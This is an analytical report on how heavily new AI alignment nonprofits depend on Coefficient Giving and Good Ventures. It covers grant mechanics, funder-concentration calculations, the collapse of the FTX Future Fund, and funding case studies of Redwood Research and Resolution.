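# How far new AI alignment groups depend on a single philanthropic funder

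## Who pays new alignment groups, and how does a grant work?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. AI safety is the wider effort to prevent serious harm from such systems. Companies and universities do part of the alignment work. Small nonprofit groups do another part, and most of them live on grants because they have little to sell. Most of the philanthropic money for those grants has come from Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna, a former newspaper reporter. A typical grant involves the couple's foundation, an adviser that picks the recipients, and the group that receives the money. People usually name the adviser as the funder, but the foundation is the party that can withdraw the money.

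### The foundation, the adviser and the groups

According to Forbes India, the foundation Good Ventures held about $10 billion in late 2025, Moskovitz himself held another $11 billion, and there was more in donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor gives up the money permanently, then recommends where the charity should send it. Good Ventures has no full-time staff and accepts no unsolicited requests, so a new group cannot apply to it directly.

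The group has to go through the adviser, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. It began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell and became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). Its staff look for promising work, investigate it and recommend grants. Coefficient Giving's *Who We Are* describes their role for Good Ventures as "outsourced foundation staff". Tuna told Stanford PACS, a Stanford University centre on philanthropy, that she and Moskovitz did not just hire such staff themselves because they wanted other donors to be able to use the research and recommendations too (*Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*). The new name is part of that plan. When the organisation announced it, it also turned its programmes into funds that several donors can pay into (Coefficient Giving 2025).

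The adviser is legally separate from Good Ventures. Alexander Berger, its chief executive, said a large part of the reason for keeping it separate was the ambition to work with many donors (Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*). But Tuna chairs the board of the company that employs the grantmaking staff, and she and Moskovitz hold two of the board's four seats, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*. The adviser is free to serve other donors, but it would be a stretch to call it independent of Tuna and Moskovitz.

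The most relevant recipients here are young groups, meaning alignment or AI safety organisations in roughly their first five years. They usually start with one founding grant, but the funding relationship can last well beyond it. Redwood Research, for example, is a technical laboratory that works on keeping AI systems under control even if they are misaligned. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the adviser helped start Redwood and still funds it.

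### Why "Open Philanthropy funded X" is imprecise

The company that employs most of Open Philanthropy's staff generally doesn't pay grants itself. It sends a formal recommendation to another body, which does its own legal checks and then pays. That body may be the Good Ventures Foundation, a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation or the National Philanthropic Trust, or a charity affiliated with Open Philanthropy. So "Open Philanthropy funded X" generally means that Open Philanthropy recommended the grant and one of these bodies paid it.

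The distinction between donor and adviser usually does no harm. Over 99.5 per cent of the grants that the adviser conditionally approves end in a payment, according to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, and in most of the exceptions the recipient asked to cancel or postpone. The distinction matters when the donor and the adviser want different things. In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from a handful of sub-causes, its term for lines of work within a larger focus area, and a group in one of them could lose its funding even if the adviser still thought well of it.

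The 99.5 per cent figure is also weaker evidence about the donors' influence than it seems. An adviser that knows what its donors will fund has little reason to approve a grant they would refuse, so it can filter out most such grants before any vote. Berger partly concedes this. He wrote that the spread of grants across causes reflects his leadership's unconstrained recommendations less than it once did, because a growing share of the money comes from partners with their own preferences.

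Those partners contribute much less than Good Ventures. Berger put their share at about 15 per cent of the funds that Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. That figure covers every cause, including global health, so the share for AI safety may differ. Grants under the adviser's call for proposals on AI governance might come from Good Ventures or from any of more than 20 other philanthropists (Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*). Berger also noted that the public grants database generally omits other donors' grants. Estimates of dependence based only on that database will therefore be somewhat too high.

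The name on a bank transfer may not show whose money it is. Forbes India reported that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz do most of their giving through Good Ventures and donor-advised funds, so a payment from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation may also be their money, sent on Coefficient Giving's recommendation. US charities have to pass a test of how much of their support comes from the public. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* says that payments from its two donor-advised funds count as public support, while payments from the Good Ventures Foundation do not. A group could therefore look broadly supported on its tax return even if all its funding came on one adviser's recommendation.

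### From first contact to renewal

A grant begins with an invitation or an application. The adviser's staff find most grantees themselves. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a recruitment post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes "passive grantmaking" (handling renewals and incoming applications) from active grantmaking, in which staff headhunt a founder for a project they think should exist. Active grantmaking takes much more staff time.

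Applications come in through published calls. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) asked for a 300-word expression of interest, with an answer due within two weeks and a decision within roughly two months, for grants of $50,000 to $5 million. People who wanted to found a research organisation could apply, but they faced a higher bar and more checks than other applicants. The governance call discouraged new organisations with broad or multiple aims and preferred a focused project, housed in a new organisation if necessary. That call closed in January 2026, and the adviser moved staff time towards finding gaps itself. Later in 2026 it opened Project Tailwind, a call specifically for founders, which uses talent scouts and pays a bounty for successful referrals (Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind*).

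Once a US nonprofit has a funder's initial interest, an investigator talks with it and writes a short note for senior colleagues, who decide whether the idea deserves more time. Some teams skip this step, especially for renewals and applicants who have already submitted a proposal. The full investigation usually takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. It covers the planned work, the likely difficulties and what the group would do with grants of different sizes. Complex and multi-year commitments usually take four to six months. The investigator then writes up the case, and the approvers decide, often within one or two weeks.

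Due diligence and payment come next. In 2024, the median wait at this stage was 22 days for US nonprofits other than universities and 40 days for similar nonprofits abroad. For universities, it was 50 days in the US and 76 elsewhere. In total, an ordinary grant to a US nonprofit took roughly two to four months from the start of the investigation to receipt of the money, not counting any time spent on an expression of interest.

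The adviser has since tried to speed this up. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator, and that staff approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first speaking to him. The adviser chose this example, and Tsimerman holds a Fields Medal, so it may not be typical. The older ranges are probably still safer for a small group to plan around, though they may now be too high.

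Once a grant is paid, the adviser requires no written reports by default, and the investigator checks in about every six months, often by phone. Renewal requires a new decision. As the end date approaches, a renewable grant goes through another investigation, which can be faster than the first and gives more weight to what the group has done since, but is otherwise similar.

### Restricted money and short terms

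A project grant pays for specified work, while general support lets an organisation spend the money as it judges best. The governance call set a higher standard for general support, based on a track record and sound finances, including "appropriate runway". A founding team can hardly show these, so many young groups will start on project money.

A group cannot build a reserve from what it saves on a restricted project grant. It must spend or formally commit the money by the grant's termination date, or else return what is left or ask for an extension. The adviser also typically limits a non-university group's indirect expenses, such as rent and accounting, to 15 per cent of its direct costs.

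Grant length also matters, because a one-year grant is easier to win but the founder must return to the investigator within months to seek more money. First grants under the governance call typically ran for one or two years at $200,000 to $2 million a year. Project Tailwind offers pre-seed grants of $200,000 to $2 million over 9 to 18 months, then seed grants of $2 million to $20 million over 18 to 36 months, and founders may ask for more before the first grant runs out (Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*). Established groups get longer or much larger commitments. The adviser recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood and $68 million over three for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI development.

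### Measuring dependence

A group's *main-funder share* is the fraction of its yearly income that comes from its largest funder. Its *runway* is the number of months it can operate on the money it already holds, calculated as cash divided by monthly spending. A promised second instalment does not count until it arrives.

The *concentration index*, which economists know as the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, takes in all the funders at once. Write each funder's share of yearly income as a fraction, square the fractions and add them:

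H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is the sum of the squares of each funder's share of a group's income. A group with one funder scores 1² = 1, and a group with four equal funders scores 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. Because n equal funders always give 1/n, the reciprocal of the index can be read as an effective number of funders. A group that gets 80 per cent of its income from one source and 10 per cent from each of two others scores 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66, which is equivalent to about one and a half equal funders, even though it has three.

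Unlike the main-funder share, the index also reflects how the rest of a group's income is divided among donors. For example, two groups might each get half their income from their largest funder. If the first group gets the other half from a single donor, its index is 0.5. If the second gets it from five donors who each supply a tenth of its income, its index is 0.3. Either group would lose half its income if its main funder left, but losing any other donor would take away half of the first group's income and a tenth of the second's.

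Both figures depend on who counts as a funder. If half of a group's income comes from Good Ventures and half from a donor-advised fund on Coefficient Giving's recommendation, the index is 0.5 by payer and 1 by adviser. Counting by adviser better shows whose judgement the group has to satisfy. Assessing the risk that a donor changes its mind requires knowing whose money is in the fund, which outsiders often can't tell. Multi-year grants should be spread over the years they cover. Otherwise, a group with a two-year grant looks wholly dependent on its funder in the first year and independent of it in the second.

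### A group with one grant and no reserve

A hypothetical group of six people spends $1.5 million a year, or $125,000 a month. Its only funding is a two-year grant of $3 million, paid at the start, so its main-funder share is 100 per cent and its index is 1. Its runway is 24 months on the first day and falls by one month each month.

Salaries stop at the end of month 24 unless the funder renews the grant. If fair notice for staff is three months (a round number, since contracts and national law vary), the director must know by the end of month 21 whether to give notice. The funder needs three months to investigate and two weeks to approve a renewal, so the process should begin around the middle of month 18.

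Even this leaves no time to look for someone else. If the answer at month 21 is no, the director has to hand out notices the same week. A new funder working at the same pace would need another three and a half months to reach a decision, which pushes every date back by that much:

| Time since the grant began | What has to happen | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | Renewal process begins, if the group wants time to find another funder | $1,250,000 |
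| 17½ months | Answer on renewal, on the same condition; otherwise the latest start for the renewal process | $812,500 |
| 21 months | Last date for an answer that still allows three months' notice | $375,000 |
| 24 months | Salaries stop | $0 |

By the same arithmetic, a new group with a one-year grant needs an answer by month 9 and has to start the renewal process at five and a half months, when it may have little to show beyond its hiring. To leave time for a second funder, it would have to start at month 2.

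The closest thing to a published timetable for renewals comes from the adviser's farm animal welfare team, not its AI teams. Coefficient Giving's *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience* gives a standard term of two years. It says the team aims to start a renewal investigation at least three months before the grant closes, and that a decision on a full application can take up to three months. If the investigation started three months before closing and the decision took another three, the six people would hear the result on the day their salaries stopped. The AI teams may well move faster, and a sensible director would ask early. The farm animal team also often gives a departing grantee an exit grant of one more year at the same annual level, which here would move the end from month 24 to month 36. These grants are at the team's sole discretion, so a director cannot budget for that year.

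## How much of the field's money comes from one source, and how did that happen?

If the six-person group in the example above lost its only funder, it would need others with money to give, and in 2025 there were few. Coefficient Giving accounted for about 72 per cent of that year's AI safety giving in the most detailed public list, and the same list implies about 54 per cent of a much larger total in 2026. Both figures are rough because Coefficient Giving publishes some grants late or not at all, and several other funders publish no yearly totals.

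### The adviser's own figures and its database

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training, events and other work that brings people into the field) in 2024. It committed $351 million in 2025, and in September 2026 it was on track for over $1 billion that year. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. These figures are commitments, so a multi-year grant presumably counts in full in the year it is approved, and part of the 2026 money will pay salaries in later years.

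Totals from Coefficient Giving's public grants database differ from its own figure of $351 million. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a directory of funders that the public grantmaking platform Manifund keeps up to date, combines two of Coefficient Giving's funds. For 2025, the Navigating Transformative AI Fund lists 189 grants worth $324.3 million, and the GCR (global catastrophic risks) Opportunities Fund lists another 43 worth $85.0 million. Their combined total of $409.3 million is well above $351 million, but the AI fund alone is below it.

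Differences in scope probably explain some of the gap. The adviser also funds AI policy, but its description of its $351 million doesn't mention that, and the second fund may well include grants that have little to do with AI. The database also keeps changing, partly because back-dated grants keep appearing. In the two weeks to 1 October 2026, the 2025 total for the GCR Opportunities Fund fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million, apparently because staff re-dated or reclassified grants.

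A tally of 2026 grants from the database alone would be far too low, because some large grants are missing. Manifund could not find the adviser's largest AI safety grant, which gave $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. The recent Redwood grant and the $10 million for Tsimerman's institute were missing too. In mid-October the two funds listed $286.9 million for 2026. Adding the three missing grants brings this to about $527 million, roughly half of what the adviser expected to commit by the end of the year.

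Other compilers have the same problem. Longterm Wiki, an aggregator, lists $63.6 million for Coefficient Giving in 2024, based on a forum overview of AI safety funding. That is well under half of Coefficient Giving's own figure of $168 million. Manifund runs a grants database called Trace, and *Announcing Trace* put its coverage at $2.8 billion and over 4,500 grants when it launched in August 2026. By 1 November it covered $3.5 billion and over 4,900 grants, an increase of a quarter in money but less than a tenth in the number of grants. According to Manifund (2026), AI assigns most of Trace's cause labels, and the compilers enter their best guesses for funders that don't report. For example, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gives $25 million in 2026 according to Trace, and $40 million according to the bulletin, which relies on private communications.

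### The share and the concentration index

The table below uses the bulletin's figures as of 1 November 2026. Many are the compiler's best guesses.

| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 ($m) | Expected in 2026 ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Adviser to Good Ventures and other donors | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors | 60 | 200 |
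| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that makes grants and investments | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | UK and Swedish pool of over a dozen donors | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Grant process that began with Jaan Tallinn's money | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | Shared grant process for several donors, new in 2026 | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | 15 | 40 |
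| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that also makes grants | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Berlin fund for individuals and early-stage groups | no figure | 10 |
| Manifund | Public grantmaking platform | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **566.2** | **1,852** |

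Coefficient Giving's share in 2025 was 409 ÷ 566.2, or 72 per cent. The concentration index for that year is:

H (2025) = 0.722² + 0.106² + 0.062² + 0.053² + 0.026² + 0.018² + 0.011² + 0.002² ≈ 0.54

The first term alone contributes 0.52, so how the rest of the money is divided among the other funders barely affects the total. The reciprocal of the total is about 1.85, which means funding is as concentrated as if it came from slightly fewer than two equal funders.

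For 2026 the share is 1,000 ÷ 1,852, or 54 per cent, and the index is:

H (2026) = 0.540² + 0.135² + 0.108² + 0.054² + 0.054² + 0.035² + 0.024² + 0.022² + (five small terms) ≈ 0.33

That is equivalent to about three funders of equal size. Coefficient Giving's share would fall even though it plans to more than double its giving, because the other listed funders' combined giving would rise more than fivefold, from $157 million in 2025 to $852 million. That $157 million is slightly less than Coefficient Giving's single grant to Resolution.

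The comparison uses mostly recorded grants for 2025 but hoped-for grants for 2026, and the second-largest hoped-for amount, from the OpenAI Foundation, is uncertain. The foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, its term for a programme that includes model safety as well as biological and cyber defence. By November it had not published a list of them. If it gave nothing to AI safety this year, Coefficient Giving's share would be 62 per cent.

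Longview's figure could also be too low. The $200 million comes from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. The summer 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* instead uses Longview's website, where the running total rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. Doubling that increase gives $354 million for the year, which would reduce Coefficient Giving's share to 50 per cent. These 2026 figures don't support much more precision than a range of 50 to 62 per cent.

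The 2025 share is more certain. The main gap in the data is Astralis, which deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months but has no separate figure for 2025. Counting $30 million for that year would lower the share only to 69 per cent.

### What the count omits or counts twice

The table leaves out most company and government spending. AI companies employ their own safety researchers, and a rough estimate from 2023 put the cost across four companies at $32 million a year. That estimate assumed teams of 5 to 40 people and is probably far too low now. Nvidia, the chip maker, has promised UK researchers computing time worth $250 million over five years for work on the safety and security of AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute runs a pooled alignment fund of over £27 million with several companies and philanthropies.

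Including all this would lower Coefficient Giving's share of total spending, perhaps by a lot. But these other sources would matter less to a young nonprofit, which can't pay its staff from a company's salary budget or with computing time. Some government money also comes from the main funder. Open Philanthropy provided $5 million of the $20 million that the US National Science Foundation announced for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024.

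Money that one funder gives to another can appear in the table twice. In 2025, Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. This has little effect on the total, because BlueDot's entire expected giving in 2026 is only 0.6 per cent of it. But such transfers can be a large share of a small fund's income. Open Philanthropy provided about 45 per cent of the Long-Term Future Fund's 2022 income, according to EA Funds' *April 2023* (2023), a report on the fund's grants. A researcher with a grant from each would seem to have two independent funders, even though nearly half of the fund's money came from Open Philanthropy.

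The fund tried to reduce this dependence with a matching scheme. For six months, Open Philanthropy would match small donors' gifts two to one, up to $3.5 million in total. If that meant two dollars from Open Philanthropy for each dollar from a small donor, as such ratios usually do, then two-thirds of the money raised through the match came from the funder the fund was trying to depend on less. The scheme could still have reduced the dependence in the long run if the small donors kept giving after the match ended.

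Counting by donor instead of adviser also changes the shares slightly. Dustin Moskovitz supplies $29.03 million of SFF's 2026 main round, and a tentative funder list for the first round of Lightcone Commons included about $5 million from him. Moskovitz and Tuna's share of the money in the table would be 56 per cent if they supplied everything Coefficient Giving moves in 2026, and 48 per cent if other donors supplied 15 per cent of it, as they did in 2024 across all causes. The adviser's share is 54 per cent in both cases.

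One published comparison is hard to reconcile with the bulletin. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropists gave roughly $9 billion to $15 billion to limit climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies between $450 million and $750 million for the AI field, of which Coefficient Giving's own $168 million for 2024 would be only 22 to 37 per cent.

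Part of the discrepancy may come from policy grants that the $168 million doesn't cover, and the estimate of the field may include donors whom Manifund doesn't list. The adviser made the comparison in an appeal to new donors and gave it only as a round multiple, so it is weak evidence. The same article describes the adviser and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy. The bulletin's 72 per cent is probably the better guide for a young alignment group, since it covers the funders such a group might realistically approach rather than all philanthropy related to AI risk.

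### Why there were so few other large donors

For most of the field's history, very few rich people gave to AI safety regularly. By one estimate, the field spent about $9 million in 2017. Large gifts tended to be one-offs. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015. In 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, received $4 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency donor. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, gave every year, and by 2023 it had given about $307 million to AI safety.

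The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. Manifund reports that this money seems not to have materialised, and the foundation has removed the figure from its website. In the summer of 2026, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time. AI had become far more prominent, but this had not yet brought in much money from new donors.

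Open Philanthropy's original job also contributed. Alexander Berger explained in 2024 that his organisation had concentrated on finding enough good grants to meet Good Ventures' spending targets, and planned to serve other donors once it had reached them. This order was reasonable, since Good Ventures had money waiting, but it meant that the field's largest professional staff spent years placing one couple's money and comparatively little time recruiting other donors. Berger called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk.

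Another common explanation is that people who might have become donors heard that they should work on the problem directly instead of "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. There is little evidence that anyone actively discouraged earning to give. But 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, did argue that AI safety was probably short of talented people more than money, because an organisation can raise money quickly but can't train researchers quickly. Readers who agreed would have had less reason to choose a career for its salary.

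Donations from ordinary salaries could hardly have changed the totals, however. Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity, had over 8,000 members by 2023. Its members donated $22.7 million across all causes in 2021, of which perhaps $1 million went to AI safety. Ten times that $1 million would still have been small beside Open Philanthropy's roughly $73 million for AI safety in 2022. Earning to give did produce one founder of a very valuable company, but it would have had to produce a few more to make a real difference.

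### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was the best-known example of earning to give. In late February 2022 his foundation publicly launched the Future Fund to support work on humanity's long-term prospects. Within about four months the Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth roughly $132 million, including 76 for AI worth $20 million. Its published grants list suggests that by August it had awarded or promised about $32 million for AI safety, though it may not have paid everything it promised.

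The Future Fund's $32 million made it a serious second funder in 2022. Public grant lists for that year show about $7 million for AI safety from SFF and about $5 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. Open Philanthropy supplied about 62 per cent of the four funders' total. Without the Future Fund, its share would have been 86 per cent. The difference is large, though these shares are rough, partly because the Long-Term Future Fund was itself spending Open Philanthropy's money.

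The Future Fund also moved quickly and let many people make decisions. Its open call ran for three weeks, drew more than 1,700 applications and led to 69 grants. More than 100 "regrantors", outsiders with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars each, could recommend grants on their own judgement. The Fund's staff then screened the proposals for possible harms and conflicts of interest, typically within 72 hours. Regrantors accounted for 60 of the 76 AI grants. A founder turned down by one regrantor could try another, which was an improvement on depending on a single investigator. But all the regrantors were spending the same donor's money, so having many of them didn't protect founders when that money disappeared.

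The Fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. They wrote in an open letter that the Fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed to, according to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022). Some grantees had hired people or made plans expecting money they never received.

Grantees who had already been paid faced a different problem. In a bankruptcy, the people managing the failed company can try to recover its past gifts to repay its creditors, which is known as clawback. According to the examiner's findings, quoted in a forum post on the *FTX Examiner Report*, the FTX estate collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without going to court. According to the post, many people and groups with grants below $50,000 also received clawback letters. The estate's lawyers thought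 that pursuing the smallest gifts would cost more than it recovered, but small grantees could not know which gifts the lawyers would consider too small to pursue.

For some groups the uncertainty lasted a year or more. In October 2023 the FTX estate asked a court for permission to subpoena the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that had received at least $6.5 million from FTX in 2022 (Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023)). A group in this position can have plenty of cash but not know how much of it is safe to spend, so its runway may be shorter than its bank balance suggests.

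For most stranded grantees, Open Philanthropy was the obvious funder to turn to. In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, it invited requests from Future Fund grantees working in its own areas, including AI risk. It would consider people who had never received their money and people who wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy says it later recommended $753,162 for the career transitions of affected individuals. That figure excludes support for organisations, so it understates Open Philanthropy's total support for affected grantees by an unknown amount.

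At the same time, Open Philanthropy had temporarily paused most new "longtermist" funding, meaning grants for work on the long-run future, which then included AI safety. It continued to honour existing commitments, to prevent costly disruption at its core grantees and to consider urgent requests. Future Fund grantees had to compete with everyone else for what remained. So in the same month, it became much harder for a new group without an existing relationship to get money from either of the field's two largest funders. Smaller funds were affected too. In April 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund was unsure of its future income and put on hold about 40 per cent of the grants that would otherwise have met its standard for funding.

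### Did Open Philanthropy discourage the alternatives?

Oliver Habryka largely blames Open Philanthropy for how centralised the funding became. He runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the online forum LessWrong, and had worked for years on ways to bring in other donors. One was SFF, where part-time evaluators recommend grants for a donor to fund. Another was Lightspeed Grants, which planned to distribute $5 million in its first round. Most of the money for both came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In a public exchange in 2024, Habryka said that Open Philanthropy had declined to fund these projects and repeatedly discouraged him from working on them.

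Another participant objected that both schemes already had a donor in Tallinn. If he wanted to give money away, it was natural for him to pay for the system that distributed it, and this made him an independent funder. If Open Philanthropy had paid instead, the participant argued, the schemes would have become another channel for Good Ventures' money.

This is a good objection to a request for grant money, but Habryka said he had instead asked Open Philanthropy to pay for software development and running costs, so that donors besides Tallinn could use Lightspeed. A one-off payment might have increased the number of independent donors without making any of them dependent on Good Ventures. He conceded that it wasn't crazy to leave Tallinn to pay. He thought the discouragement did more damage, and it had come mostly from conversations with Open Philanthropy's staff and people close to them.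 During his last funding request, he said, Open Philanthropy told him after six months of delays that it wouldn't fund anything except LessWrong, before he had even said how much the other projects would cost. His best guess was that it had never properly considered Lightspeed.

Moskovitz replied that he too wanted more funders, and that Good Ventures' position as sole funder made that harder and caused other problems. He was sorry to hear that Open Philanthropy "may have actively dissuaded" Habryka. He agreed that they had recently lost valuable time and energy, and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for it. When FTX arrived, he felt that more funders were on the way, and he returned to the problem only after FTX was gone. When someone else called it a mistake to have treated two funders as enough, he answered that he had seen the second funder as a sign of momentum and had never thought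 two were enough.

His apology supports part of the charge. He accepted that the field had lost time in finding other donors, which is significant because he had the most money at stake. But "may have" leaves open what the staff told Habryka, and the account of those conversations is Habryka's own. Habryka also had a grievance, since Open Philanthropy had cut its support for most of his organisation's work. Still, when a funder supplies most of a field's money, its staff can discourage a project with a lukewarm remark that they may not remember making.

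Even if Habryka is entirely right about the discouragement, it probably explains only a small part of the concentration. SFF distributed $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. If better support had helped SFF and Lightspeed attract another $50 million a year from new donors, Coefficient Giving's share in 2025 would have been 66 per cent instead of 72. Other funders would have had to give $252 million more that year to bring it down to half, which is far more than either scheme had ever distributed. A single additional donor on the scale of Good Ventures could have closed that gap, and a well-run Lightspeed might have helped to recruit one. But there were very few such donors, and the one who appeared in 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried, was spending money owed to customers of his exchange, FTX.

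## How dependent are particular new groups?

Coefficient Giving provided 72 per cent of AI safety giving in 2025, but its share of a single group's funding can be very different. Resolution opened in 2026 with Coefficient Giving as its only funder. Redwood Research got roughly 69 per cent of its income from Open Philanthropy between 2021 and 2024. METR, a nonprofit that measures what advanced AI agents can do, lists more than a dozen supporters on its website, but Coefficient Giving is not among them. For most other young groups, there are too few public figures to make an estimate.

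### Estimating a share from public records

An outsider can estimate how much a group depends on its main funder by dividing that funder's grants to the group by the group's income over the same period. The grant figures are in the funder's public database. A US charity reports its income on Form 990, a public yearly tax return. The public copy usually leaves out donors' names, so the return alone won't show who the main funder is. UK charities file yearly accounts with the Charity Commission. A small UK company may file only a balance sheet, which doesn't show its income.

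A grant that covers several years has to be spread over its term:

share in a year = (grant × months of the term in that year ÷ months in the whole term) ÷ income in that year

With several grants, the same calculation applies to each one, and the results add up.

### Redwood, worked in full

ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* includes Redwood's tax returns for 2021 to 2024. In August 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $10.7 million to Redwood over 18 months, or about $594,000 a month. If the term began on 1 August, five of those months fall in 2022, twelve in 2023 and one in 2024.

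| Year | Redwood's income | Redwood's spending | The grant, spread by month | Grant ÷ income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $12,049,894 | $12,759,191 | $2,972,222 | 25% |
| 2023 | $10,036,347 | $12,590,834 | $7,133,333 | 71% |
| 2024 | $22,060 | $2,922,498 | $594,444 | 2,695% |

The 2024 figure is impossible. US nonprofits generally record an unconditional grant as income in the year the funder promises it, even if the money is for later years. The formula spreads the grant across years but leaves the income in the year it was recorded, so it can be very inaccurate for a group that gets a few large grants.

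Comparing several years of grants with several years of income mostly fixes this. Redwood's income from 2021 to 2024 was $36.0 million. It had received over $9.4 million from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, according to the EA Forum wiki entry *Redwood Research*. Adding the $10.7 million brings the total to at least $20.1 million, or 56 per cent of the four years' income. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a critical essay on Substack, puts the total in Open Philanthropy's database at about $25 million, which would raise the share to 69 per cent, or 66 per cent if that total includes a $1.1 million grant from 2025.

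SFF had given Redwood nearly $1.3 million by July 2022. That leaves roughly $9 million from donors not named in the returns. Redwood's concentration index for the period is about 0.48 if that money came from many small donors and about 0.55 if it came from one. Either way, Redwood's funding was about as concentrated as if it had come from two equal funders.

Redwood's income then fell from $10.0 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* takes this as a sign of fragility, though it allows that a grant cycle may simply have ended. Redwood wasn't about to close. It still had net assets of $6.5 million at the end of 2024, enough for about 27 months at that year's rate of spending if it could have spent all of them. (Its spending had been much higher before, when it also ran a shared office called Constellation.)

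Redwood recorded only $9,659 in contributions from all donors in 2024, a year in which it recorded no large new grant from its main funder. Other donors may have held back because Redwood had money in reserve, so they might still have given in an emergency. But the low total suggests that the 69 per cent figure understates how much Redwood relied on Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, also sat on Redwood's board until November 2023.

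### Redwood's $36 million and its $70 million

Press reports and Coefficient Giving give different figures for Redwood's current support. Smith reported that Redwood received a $36 million grant in November 2025. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) described Redwood as running on that grant in September 2026. The same month, Coefficient Giving wrote that two of its grantmakers had recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over the next two years.

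The simplest explanation is that these are two successive grants and the press used the figure for the older one. Neither Smith nor Coefficient Giving makes clear whether the grants overlap. If the $70 million is in addition to the $36 million, Coefficient Giving has committed more than $106 million to Redwood in under a year. The total is lower if the new grant replaces whatever was left of the earlier one, so the sum of the two figures is only an upper estimate.

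Even on the smaller reading, Redwood gets at least $35 million a year, twelve times what it spent in 2024. Other donors would have to give Redwood another $35 million a year to bring Coefficient Giving's share down to half, which is as much as SFF gave to the entire field in 2025.

### Resolution, a group with one funder by design

Resolution, originally called Sequent, started in June 2026. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reports that it had announced its $160 million from Coefficient Giving by 10 July. Resolution describes Coefficient Giving as its "sole funder to start" in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Resolution's main-funder share is therefore 100 per cent and its concentration index is 1.

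Of the $160 million headline figure, only $108 million is unconditional. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. These conditions may be reasonable, since a group that hires slowly also needs less money. But they give Coefficient Giving a further say while the work is under way, and a cautious director would count on only the $108 million when signing long leases and contracts.

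Resolution has not said how long the money should last, so outsiders can't calculate its runway. The base would last three years at $36 million a year, roughly the pace of Redwood's new grant, or two years at $54 million a year.

The argument for starting with a single funder is speed. Resolution went from its first conversation with Coefficient Giving to a confirmed grant in six weeks. Raising the same sum from five donors, each with its own investigation, would probably have taken much longer, and might not have worked for a group with no results yet. Resolution says it wants to raise larger sums from a mix of sources once it has demonstrated success with partly automated alignment research.

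That plan depends on the research going well. If the first results disappoint, Resolution will have little to offer other donors when it most needs them. It also expects to grow, which makes the target harder to reach. Even matching the $108 million base would take more than any listed funder expects to give to the whole field in 2026, except Coefficient Giving, the OpenAI Foundation and Longview.

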